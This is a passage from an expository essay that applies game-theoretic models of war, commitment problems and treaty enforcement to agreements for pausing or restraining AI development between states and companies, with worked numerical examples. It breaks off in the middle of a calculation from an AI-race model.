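Fearon accepted that an indivisible issue can prevent a deal, but doubted that this explains many wars. States can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody considered having the candidates alternate. Custom and domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne itself, ruled that out.

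Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, the prize is worth 1 and can't be divided, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.3 to each, and a coin toss for the prize is worth 0.5, so there is a deal that both prefer even without dividing the prize. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still get 0.3 by fighting, so the toss won't prevent war unless both sides can bind themselves in advance to accept the result. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

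Powell argues that rational rivals fight for two basic reasons: private information and commitment problems. Fearon described three commitment problems. One arises when power is about to shift, another when striking first gives an advantage, and the third when the parties are bargaining over something that will make its owner stronger.

### Preventive war

Suppose A and B divide one unit of benefit in every period, forever. A is the rising side, with a probability of winning a war of 0.4 now and 0.4 + *D* from the next period on. The winner would take the whole unit in every period, but war would reduce each side's benefit by 0.2 per period. Both sides know all this and have the same discount factor, δ.

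If B fights now, it can expect 1 − 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.4, in every period. Receiving 1 in every period, starting today, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4/(1 − δ) to B.

If B waits, a war from the next period on would give it only 0.4 − *D* per period. Fearon assumes that the rising side makes the demands, so A will then offer B exactly that much, and B will accept. (If *D* is more than 0.4, B gets nothing.) A can try to make up for this by giving B the whole of the first unit, but it has no more than that to give. Waiting is therefore worth at most

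1 + δ(0.4 − *D*)/(1 − δ)

B fights if war now is worth more:

0.4/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(0.4 − *D*)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 0.4 > 1 − δ + 0.4δ − δ*D*, and so

*D* > 0.6(1 − δ)/δ

With a discount factor of 0.9, B fights if *D* is more than about 0.067. A rise in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.47 is enough to cause a war, even if A offers B everything in the first period.

With a discount factor of 0.5, no possible shift makes B fight, because war now would be worth 0.8 to B and the first unit alone is worth 1. Patience earned a party a larger share in Rubinstein's model, but here it leads to war because a patient state cares more about the many bad periods to come than about one good one.

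The war is still wasteful, because an even split in every period would give each side 0.5, while war now gives A 0.2 and B 0.4. B would accept the even split if A could commit to it. But once A is stronger, it can cut B's share to 0.4 − *D*, and B will accept this because it would get no more by fighting.

As Fearon stressed, the declining state, here B, fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept. Neither side has misjudged the other, and A need not be planning an attack. B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain nothing by demanding them, and B would not need to fight now.

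Fearon found this logic in the origins of the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia was growing stronger and would push harder in the Balkans, which could destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon did not think this was enough to cause the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

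A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its future strength. For example, European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. Sharing chips or models might serve the same purpose in an AI race, if the recipient could rely on keeping them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the power-shift problem to AI. A small American lead might compound, because better AI could help build still better AI. At the extreme, the lead might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Promises made before such a shift would have to hold after it. By then, a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a government whose economy AI had multiplied, and the officials who made the promises might have left office or changed their minds.

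Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, and they note that rivals would be unsure about it too. Rivals might also doubt that the United States was close to getting it or would use it to threaten their survival. The more they doubted these things, the less reassurance they would need.

### Striking first

Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

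To put this in terms of the bargaining range, let *f* be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *s* its chance if B attacks first. A keeps the peace only if it gets at least *f* − *a*, and B keeps it only if A gets no more than *s* + *b*. No peaceful division satisfies both if

*f* − *s* > *a* + *b*

Suppose that A and B are otherwise evenly matched and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. If attacking first raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.6, each side needs a share of at least 0.4 to keep the peace, so an even split works. If it raises the chance to 0.75, each side needs 0.55, and the two shares add up to more than 1. Both would still prefer an even split to war, because they can't both strike first. But a side that expected the other to honour the split would do better by attacking.

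Fearon doubted that the advantage of attacking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders strongly believed in that advantage in 1914, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that the advantage narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to war, which makes other problems harder to solve.

In an AI race, striking first could mean attacking a rival's data centres. It could also mean a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by one party while the others keep the agreement. If the others could still catch up, they could punish a breakout by racing again. If the first mover became unstoppable, they would have no way to punish it.

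*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. A country considering a nuclear first strike has to weigh the prize against the damage it will suffer if the strike fails. Ignoring any harm the country incurs simply by striking, a strike with a 50% chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least as much as the damage. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth at least nine times as much. In the paper's AGI race, the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect a player's decision, because the player can't make disaster less likely by waiting.

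The conclusion depends mostly on that last assumption, which is reasonable if the rival will press ahead regardless. But a pause is meant to make both sides wait. If each believed the other would wait, the size of the disaster would matter again, and a larger one would be a stronger reason to keep the agreement.

### Bargaining over sources of power

Some things states bargain over, such as high ground near a border, make their owner stronger in the next round of bargaining. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had apparently wanted to avoid.

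Powell reports a surprising result from later work by Fearon. If each such concession is small and changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. The weaker side gives up a little, becomes a little weaker and then gives up a little more. It may lose a great deal this way, but at no point would fighting be better for it than making the next concession.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a border moves past a mountain pass. How large the jump has to be depends on who has the bargaining power. In one version Powell worked out, the side making the concession also makes the offers, and war destroys a fraction *d* of all the benefits. Very patient states then fight if the jump in the chance of winning exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the threshold is 0.25.

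Compute is plausibly both a good to be divided and a source of future bargaining power. In the previous section, two developers divided a unit of compute as if it were money, but the developer with the larger share would also train the better models. It could use those models to earn money for more chips and speed up its next round of research, and then demand a still larger share when the agreement came up for renewal.

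Chips are easy to divide into small lots, which should favour gradual and peaceful adjustment. But concessions near a threshold would be dangerous. If a certain amount of compute were just enough to automate AI research, a concession that took one side past that amount could be worth fighting over, even if an equally large concession elsewhere were not. Negotiators may not know where such thresholds are.

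### Powell's general condition

Powell showed that all three problems share the same mechanism. In each, one side has to concede enough to satisfy a temporarily strong rival, but it can't do so all at once. It has to promise the remaining concessions for later, when it will be strong enough to break that promise.

Let *V* be the value of all present and future benefits. Let *W*₁ be what the rising side could secure by fighting now, *W*₁′ what it could secure by fighting one period later, and *W*₂ what the declining side could secure by fighting now. The rising side will never settle for less than *W*₁′ once it is stronger, so the most it can credibly offer is the whole of the first unit plus δ(*V* − *W*₁′). The declining side fights if *W*₂ is larger than this. Since *V* equals 1 + δ*V*, we can rearrange the condition as

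δ*W*₁′ − *W*₁ > *V* − (*W*₁ + *W*₂)

If the shift in power over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, there is no deal that both sides would keep. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

In the preventive-war example with a discount factor of 0.9, *V* is 10, *W*₁ is 2 and *W*₂ is 4, so the surplus is 4. *W*₁′ is 2 + 10*D*, and the condition holds only if *D* is more than about 0.467, which is seven times the earlier figure of 0.067.

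The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about later bargaining. Fearon assumes that the rising state takes the whole surplus once it is stronger, whereas if Powell's condition holds, war would occur even if the rising state took none of it. The table adds the case in which the two states split the surplus equally, as in Nash's solution.

| Who gets the surplus from the second period on | B's share per period | B fights now if *D* is more than |
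|---|---|---|
| A takes all of it | 0.4 − *D* | 0.067 |
| A and B split it equally | 0.6 − *D* | 0.267 |
| B takes all of it | 0.8 − *D* | 0.467 |

How the parties expect to divide future gains can therefore decide whether they fight now. For any *D* between 0.067 and 0.467, peace is possible if the declining side can count on a large enough part of the surplus later. An institution that guaranteed a lagging country some share of the benefits of AI could prevent a conflict without slowing the power shift, as long as the leader could not abolish the institution.

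Pre-emption meets the same condition, a shift in power, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. When the parties bargain over a source of power, the concession itself shifts power.

Powell also described a commitment problem that can arise without a shift in power. If two states can keep the peace only by arming heavily forever, at least one may prefer to fight once and save the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Two governments that paused AI development but kept huge idle data centres ready in case the other cheated could face a milder version of this problem.

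### Where a race differs from a war

War is an outside option in Fearon's model because it ends the bargaining and fixes who gets what. An AI race is usually only the disagreement point, meaning what happens while the countries haven't agreed. Refusing a pause therefore doesn't fix what each country gets unless racing will soon settle who wins.

Powell's mechanism applies beyond war, and he also uses it to explain coups and laws that protect a policy from the next government. It requires some wasteful way for a party to lock in a share while it is still strong. A government that is falling behind might do this by preventive action, and proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage rely on that possibility. A company can't attack its competitor by force, but it can cut prices, sign up customers or rush out a model. These are a substitute for war only if they give the company a lasting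 advantage. If rivals can copy its work within months, it has locked in nothing, and the model of preventive war is little help in predicting what it will do.

A pause in AI development also reverses the roles in the model of preventive war. In that model, the rising side wants peace so that it can keep growing. A pause would stop that growth, so the declining side should want it most, and the rising side should want something in return for agreeing. If both sides kept the pause, there would be no power shift to fear, and the commitment problem would be whether the rising side had really stopped.

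A rival government may care less than a lawyer does about the line between companies and states. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A shift in power between two firms could therefore alarm a government capable of going to war, even though the firms themselves can't fight each other.

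Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift military power between nuclear states very much. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming first strike nor a perfect defence, because nobody could test such a system realistically and the other side could use decoys or different ways of delivering its weapons. Even a country with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear rival. If he is right, *D* is small where it matters most. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent would have the same reason to attack as one that expected this correctly.

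### Do commitment problems explain too much?

No world government enforces agreements between states, in peacetime or in war. Critics can therefore object that an inability to commit cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not. Fearon agreed that a constant cannot explain a difference, but he replied that models of the mechanism show which other factors matter, such as the size of the power shift and the cost of fighting. In the example, states without a world government can remain at peace if *D* is 0.05 but go to war if *D* is 0.5.

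Powell had a related worry, that "commitment problem" would become a catch-all label if it meant something different in every case. His general condition is a good answer in theory, but it is hard to apply because nobody can reliably measure how much a six-month lead in AI changes a country's prospects. Until someone can, an analyst can explain almost any failed negotiation by supposing that the shift in power was large enough. If someone says that an AI agreement is impossible because states can't trust each other, it is fair to ask how large a shift they have in mind and how bad they think the alternative would be.

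A more damaging objection concerns how wars end. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended short of total military victory. If two states fought because neither could trust the other to keep a deal, it is hard to see why they could later make one. If they could make a deal while the problem remained, the problem can't have caused the war.

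In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, each side is tempted to break a settlement with a surprise attack. Fighting can remove this commitment problem by destroying resources, which leaves less for a successful attack to win. Eventually both sides can believe that a peace will last, but by then the war may have destroyed more than the original prize was worth.

Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, conceded that explanations based on commitment problems alone have difficulty accounting for settlements. He therefore combined commitment problems with private information, a cause he had treated separately in 1995. In his model, a government faces rebels who may be weak or strong, and it can't commit to keeping an offer once they accept it. Weak rebels would like to accept a modest offer, but accepting would reveal their weakness and lead the government to cut the offer, which economists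 call a ratchet effect. Weak rebels therefore refuse, just as strong ones do, and the government learns nothing from making offers.

The government can still learn by fighting, because weak rebels may collapse and strong ones will not. The longer the rebels survive, the surer the government becomes that they are strong, and eventually it makes an offer that both weak and strong rebels would accept. The war ends in a settlement even though the government's inability to commit helped cause it. Fearon concluded that it is wrong to separate information and commitment problems too sharply, though he did not claim that this explanation accounts for more wars than the alternatives.

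AI negotiations could have a ratchet effect. A government that readily accepted a small share of permitted compute would reveal how much it feared the race, and its rival could ask for further concessions at the next review. The government might therefore refuse terms it would gladly accept if it knew they would last.

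## How an agreement can hold without an outside enforcer

An agreement can last without a court to enforce it if each party expects to lose more from its collapse than it could gain by breaking it. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Fearon pointed out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was self-enforcing because each side could easily detect a test by the other and resume its own. The threat of resumed testing worked because the two sides faced the choice of whether to test again and again.

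### Repetition and the delay before punishment

Suppose A and B have agreed to a pause, and each decides every month whether to keep it. Each gets 3 a month if both pause and 1 if both race. A party that secretly races while the other pauses gets 5, so cheating is a little more tempting than in the earlier examples. Both follow the grim trigger rule, under which each pauses until it catches the other cheating and then races forever. Catching a cheat takes *k* months.

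A party that keeps the agreement gets 3 a month forever, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A party that cheats gets 5 a month for *k* months and 1 a month after that, which is worth

[5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ)

Cheating doesn't pay if 3 is at least 5 − 4δᵏ, and so if

δᵏ ≥ 0.5

| Months before punishment (*k*) | Lowest monthly discount factor that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
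| 12 | 0.94 |

The quantity δᵏ is the value today of one unit received when the punishment begins. With these payoffs, the agreement holds if δᵏ is at least one half, so faster detection can make up for impatience. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.8 would keep the pause even if catching it cheating took three years. A company that feared bankruptcy, and valued next year's profits at a third of this year's, would keep the pause only if its rivals could catch it within about seven and a half months.

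The discount factor also has to include the chance that the agreement will end for some other reason, such as an election. If a party has a monthly discount factor of 0.99 but sees a 5% chance each month that the deal will lapse, its effective discount factor is about 0.94. That is high enough to sustain the agreement if detection takes six months, but slightly too low if it takes twelve.

A pause with a fixed end date has a further weakness. In the last month neither party has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. Both can foresee this, so they have no future cooperation to lose in the month before either, and by backward induction the pause fails from the start. Fearon gave this problem little weight because small changes in the assumptions can remove it, for example if the parties don't know for certain which month will be the last. Still, it is one reason to prefer a pause that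 lasts until some safety condition is met.

### When one breach decides everything

The threat to resume racing cannot deter a breakout that gives the cheater a lead nobody can close. The cheater would get 5 a month forever, whatever the others do, instead of the 3 a month it would get by keeping the agreement, so it will cheat however patient it is.

Most real cases would be less certain. Let π be the probability that a breakout succeeds for good before the others respond. The condition becomes

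(1 − π)δᵏ ≥ 0.5

With a monthly discount factor of 0.95 and a delay of six months, δᵏ is about 0.74, so the agreement holds only if π is at most 0.32. If π is above one half, the agreement fails however patient the parties are.

Fearon saw the same difficulty in civil wars. A faction that takes power by breaking a deal can cripple its opponents, who then can't retaliate. An AI agreement would have this problem if the other parties couldn't detect and answer a breach before the breakout succeeded. The length of this response window is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about whether a pause could work stems from different estimates of it.

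### Patience makes the bargaining harder

Patient states fear retaliation more, which is why political scientists used to treat patience as good for cooperation. Fearon objected that patient states also have more reason to hold out for better terms before agreeing.

In his model, two states prefer different drafts of a treaty, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give way first, as in a war of attrition. In one of his examples, the better draft is worth 1 a year more to a state than the worse one, and having no treaty is worth 5 a year less than the worse draft. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. A state loses 5 a year by waiting, so waiting is just worthwhile if the other side gives way at a rate of 0.5 a year. If both sides give way at that rate, the expected delay is one year, and the chance of a deal within the first year is about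 63%.

If both states are more patient, with a discount rate of 2%, the better draft is worth 50 more than the worse one. Each side will then wait even if the other gives way at a rate of only 0.1 a year. The expected delay rises to five years, and the chance of a deal in the first year falls to about 18%.

These figures describe the model's slowest equilibrium, and in others one side concedes at once. The states might also split the difference between the drafts. Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when states can compromise this way and each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. His model shows that patient states can end up in long standoffs, but not that they usually will.

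He thought the early Cold War was such a case. In 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but he expected the other side to tire of it first. An American official who expected export controls to weaken Chinese AI developers might reason the same way. An outsider could easily mistake this for a fear that China would cheat.

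The model also implies that states will argue less over a short agreement than over a permanent one, because less depends on the terms. A six-month pause should be easier to sign than a treaty meant to last for decades. But a party to a short pause has less to lose by breaking it, so the pause may be harder to enforce.

### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

Under the grim trigger, both parties get 1 a month forever after a breach, although each could get 3 if they started again. The party that cheated can propose dropping the punishment, and the injured party has good reason to agree. If both foresee this, the threat deters nobody. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that subgame-perfect equilibrium does not rule out this problem, because it requires only that no player would want to abandon the punishment alone, and the players might still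 want to abandon it together.

A punishment is more believable if the injured party gains from it. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a strategy called getting-even, in which the cheat has to cooperate while the others defect, for as long as it cheated. Suppose a party that pauses while the other races gets 0. The injured party then gets 5 a month during the punishment and has no reason to end it early. A cheat caught after one month gets 5 and then 0, when it could have had 3 and 3. With a discount factor of δ, this deters cheating if 3 + 3δ is at least 5. δ therefore has to be at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 under the grim trigger, so the parties have to be more patient if they can only use punishments they would really carry out.

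If one party to an AI agreement cheated, the other could get even by catching up while the cheat left its data centres idle. The cheat might accept this to restore the agreement. But if racing alone were dangerous for the racer too, the injured party might not want to do it. It would then need another punishment that harmed the cheat more than itself, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips.

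Renegotiation doesn't undermine every threat. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that the injured party can turn down an offer to start again if it gets something better by refusing. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, studied games in which many players punish someone for cheating one partner. They found that if everyone can see the breach, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken enforcement.

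### Why large treaties may achieve little

Barrett applied the same test to treaties that provide a public good, meaning something that benefits countries whether or not they contribute to it. A lower risk of a worldwide AI disaster would be a public good.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each one that restrains itself gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, but loses 1.5 by doing so. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 8.5. If one leaves, the other nine continue because each still gains 7.5, while the one that left gains 9 and loses nothing. Countries therefore keep leaving until only two remain. Neither of those two leaves, because the other would then lose 1.5 to gain 1, and would stop too.

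If restraint instead costs each country 9.5, each gains only 0.5 when all ten take part. But if one left, the other nine would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so the treaty would collapse and the country that left would get nothing. All ten therefore stay.

| Cost of restraint to each country | Total gain if all ten take part | Countries in the stable treaty | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
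| 1.5 | 85 | 2 | 17 |
| 4.5 | 55 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 9.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Large treaties are stable in this model only when cooperation brings little benefit, because the remaining members are then willing to punish a country that leaves. When cooperation is very valuable, they would rather keep cooperating without that country. Barrett (1995) found a similar pattern in *The economics of international agreements*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which let countries choose how much to contribute. In one example with ten countries, only three would stay in the treaty. The treaty raised the total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

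How much Barrett's result matters for AI depends largely on how many countries have to take part. In his model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough, so the result is no argument against a pause between the United States and China. It becomes a serious problem if a dozen countries could each build dangerous systems. Even then, the result depends on Barrett's assumptions, including that countries are identical and that members always do what is best for them as a group. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) assumes that members cooperate only partially, and finds that a small coalition can grow large over time.

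Barrett also found that guaranteeing every member's compliance would barely raise the limit on membership. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as if it had left, so a treaty that deters countries from leaving will also deter them from cheating. But this assumes that countries can see what the others are doing. A country with a secret AI project would do better than one that left openly, because the others would still be pausing.

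### What good compliance shows

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and few treaties provide for much punishment. Some legal scholars concluded that enforcement matters less than game theorists think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states often comply because the treaties they write require little more than they would have done anyway.

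This could happen in the repeated game. Suppose a stricter pause would raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 4, but would also raise the payoff from cheating from 5 to 9, because a lone racer gains more when its rivals have stopped completely. The condition for keeping the agreement would rise from δᵏ ≥ 0.5 to δᵏ ≥ 0.625. Two governments for which δᵏ was 0.55 would sign the weaker pause and fully comply with it, but would not sign the stricter one. Compliance would also be high under an AI treaty that capped training runs at a size nobody planned to reach.

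Fearon replied that if the fear of cheating were keeping states from much better agreements, their leaders should be unhappy and looking for ways to solve the problem. Downs and his co-authors had not shown that American and Soviet leaders felt this way about arms control, and Fearon thought the dispute over terms had been the bigger obstacle. By the same test, a government that says it would accept a strict AI pause if it could verify one should be spending money on verification.

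### Ways to make a promise credible

Repetition doesn't help much if a party will soon be strong enough to ignore the others. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case, in which the United States wants to assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. This promise limits how AI is used rather than whether it is built, but it faces the same power-shift problem as a pause, described earlier. Both also face what Patell and Guest call a type shift, in which the government that gains the power is more aggressive than the one that made the promise.

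A government **ties its hands** by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise, for example by making the promise in public. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. If the gain is 10 and the damage to its reputation is 3, it will break the promise. The damage may also be smaller than it looks, since voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant country has less to fear from foreign disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest adding obstacles at home, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. A pause between near equals is an easier case, since any penalty above 1 was enough in the prisoner's dilemma at the start.

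**Sunk costs.** A government can also show that it is serious by spending money or giving something up immediately. In the trust game, an honest government that persuades its rival to pause raises its payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. A government that secretly plans to race raises its payoff only from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. Publicly spending 1.5 is worthwhile only for the honest government, so the rival can believe a government that does it. But if the dishonest government would get 4 by racing alone, it gains 3 from the deception and will also spend 1.5, so the spending no longer shows which government is honest. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about a decisive advantage, because an aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and will pay at least as much to look restrained.

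**Hostages and escrow.** A party can hand over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word. In escrow, a neutral third party holds the deposit. Because the deposit can still be lost, it gives the party a continuing reason to comply, which a sunk cost does not. Patell and Guest see three difficulties. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to break the agreement. A deposit, like a fine, may have become trivial by the time a party considers breaking the agreement. And a country with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force. Their most practical suggestion is to keep a large number of American AI chips in another country. The United States could keep using them remotely, so it would never need them back, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement.

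The members of an agreement can create their own enforcer. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, modelled a treaty whose members pay for an independent body to monitor and enforce compliance. But a powerful member could stop paying. An automatic penalty may be more robust, and Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This makes it harder for the parties to renegotiate their way out of punishing a breach, because they would have to agree to forgive it. A more drastic version would cut the power to a country's military data centres if it launched a first strike. However, a false alarm would do more damage if the penalty were more severe and automatic.

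**Removing the option.** A promise is strongest when its maker can no longer break it. Patell and Guest discuss AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them, and weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable, and a rival would also have to be sure that there were no secret unrestricted systems. Even a harmless-looking research system might help to invent a weapon or build an unrestricted successor. For a pause, the simplest equivalent would be to dismantle data centres. The commitment would last only until they were rebuilt, but the delay would give the other side time to respond.

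None of these devices has to be perfect. Suppose a rival would lose 2 units from a preventive war and 20 from domination by the United States. It prefers peace as long as it puts the chance of domination below 10%. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it and a 40% chance that the United States would abuse it, the overall chance is 6%. With an 80% chance of abuse, the overall chance would be 12% and the rival would prefer war, so several weak measures that together lowered the chance of abuse from 80% to 40% would prevent a war.

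According to Patell and Guest, rivals would find a promise of restraint hardest to believe if they were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. Convincing them would then take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. Measures that were once enough to reassure rivals might stop being enough as AI improves and the advantage looks more likely. Some measures could speed this up. For instance, new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are close.

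### What companies can do that states can't

Companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce, where antitrust law allows it. A company can also leave a deposit with a bank, and it can't take the deposit back by force because the state that protects the bank is far stronger than the company. Two companies can also merge, which ends the commitment problem between them. The United States and China can do none of these things. Barrett noted in his study for the FAO that a country accused of breaking a treaty can't be forced to defend itself before the International Court of Justice, or to accept a punishment if it loses.

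States can also punish a breach by restricting trade, and they can let foreign inspectors into any building in their territory, including company buildings. They can pass laws that bind every developer in the country, while a company can promise only its own restraint. But a legislature can repeal its own laws, so a law binds a government only as firmly as domestic politics allows.

A company also can't promise that its government will hold back. Even if every American developer signed a binding contract to pause, China would still have to consider whether the United States government might take over the developers' chips and researchers and continue the work itself.

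## Formal models of the race to build advanced AI

Whether an AI agreement needs enforcement depends on which game the parties are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise without a penalty doesn't change what the parties do, while in the trust game each party will keep the agreement if it expects the other to. Formal models of AI races derive the payoffs from quantities such as the value of winning, the size of a lead and the risk of disaster, so they can show which changes in those quantities would turn one game into the other.

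### Trading safety for speed

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

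In a simple case, two teams have abilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and both teams know both abilities. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 otherwise. If one team leads by 0.2, it can take 0.2 of care and still stay ahead of a rival that takes none. If it took more, the rival could overtake it, so its AI will be safe with a probability of only 0.2. The average lead is one third, so the average risk of disaster is two thirds.

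If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a small increase in care makes a team's AI safer in the half of cases where the team wins, but lowers its chance of winning by the same amount. The two effects balance when care is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is one half. Knowing the abilities makes the race more dangerous, because the teams often learn that they are close. If they learned instead that one of them led by 0.7, the leader would take more care than it would without that knowledge.

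Adding teams also raises the risk. With five teams, the risk is 80% if they know nothing about the teams' abilities, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to be careful. If they know everything about those abilities, the risk averages 83%, because the leading team has a smaller lead and can take fewer precautions without losing it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), returns to what rivals know and studies how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues cite both papers for two results that their own model shares: rivals are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are nearly level, and they have more room for restraint when the winner's advantage is smaller.

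*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology for good. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each learns this only after a long enough delay, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

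In their model, somewhat faster detection can make things worse when firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Still, the two models together suggest that inspectors should confirm that work has stopped without revealing how close each side had come to winning.

### The case for a trust game

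People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that if this is true, and if states are rational and put their own survival first, racing defeats its own purpose.

If advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals have reason to attack a project before it succeeds. A system that could overpower any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. To get so far ahead, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it against their own country's democracy.

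Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification and little enforcement.

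However, they chose the 10 and the 2 to illustrate a trust game and did not derive them from estimates of the dangers. Another of their examples shows how the same worries can lead to a race. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. The United States will therefore build superintelligence. But if an agreement could reduce that 20% to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back, even though its values are the same.

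Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that put the risk at 1%, and expected no one to attack its data centres, might assign winning alone a payoff far above 2. Their argument is strongest against people who believe that advanced AI would give the winner a decisive advantage and that it is seriously dangerous.

### A threshold that moves

Roussel and colleagues' model makes it possible to calculate where one game becomes the other. Two states each choose to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. This happens 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is.

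In this model, a pause is closer to very careful development than to a ban, because one of the states still wins the race.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, the lower of the two values that Roussel and colleagues plot. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A's chance of winning is

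0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*e*^(−0.15/0.1)) ≈ 0.818

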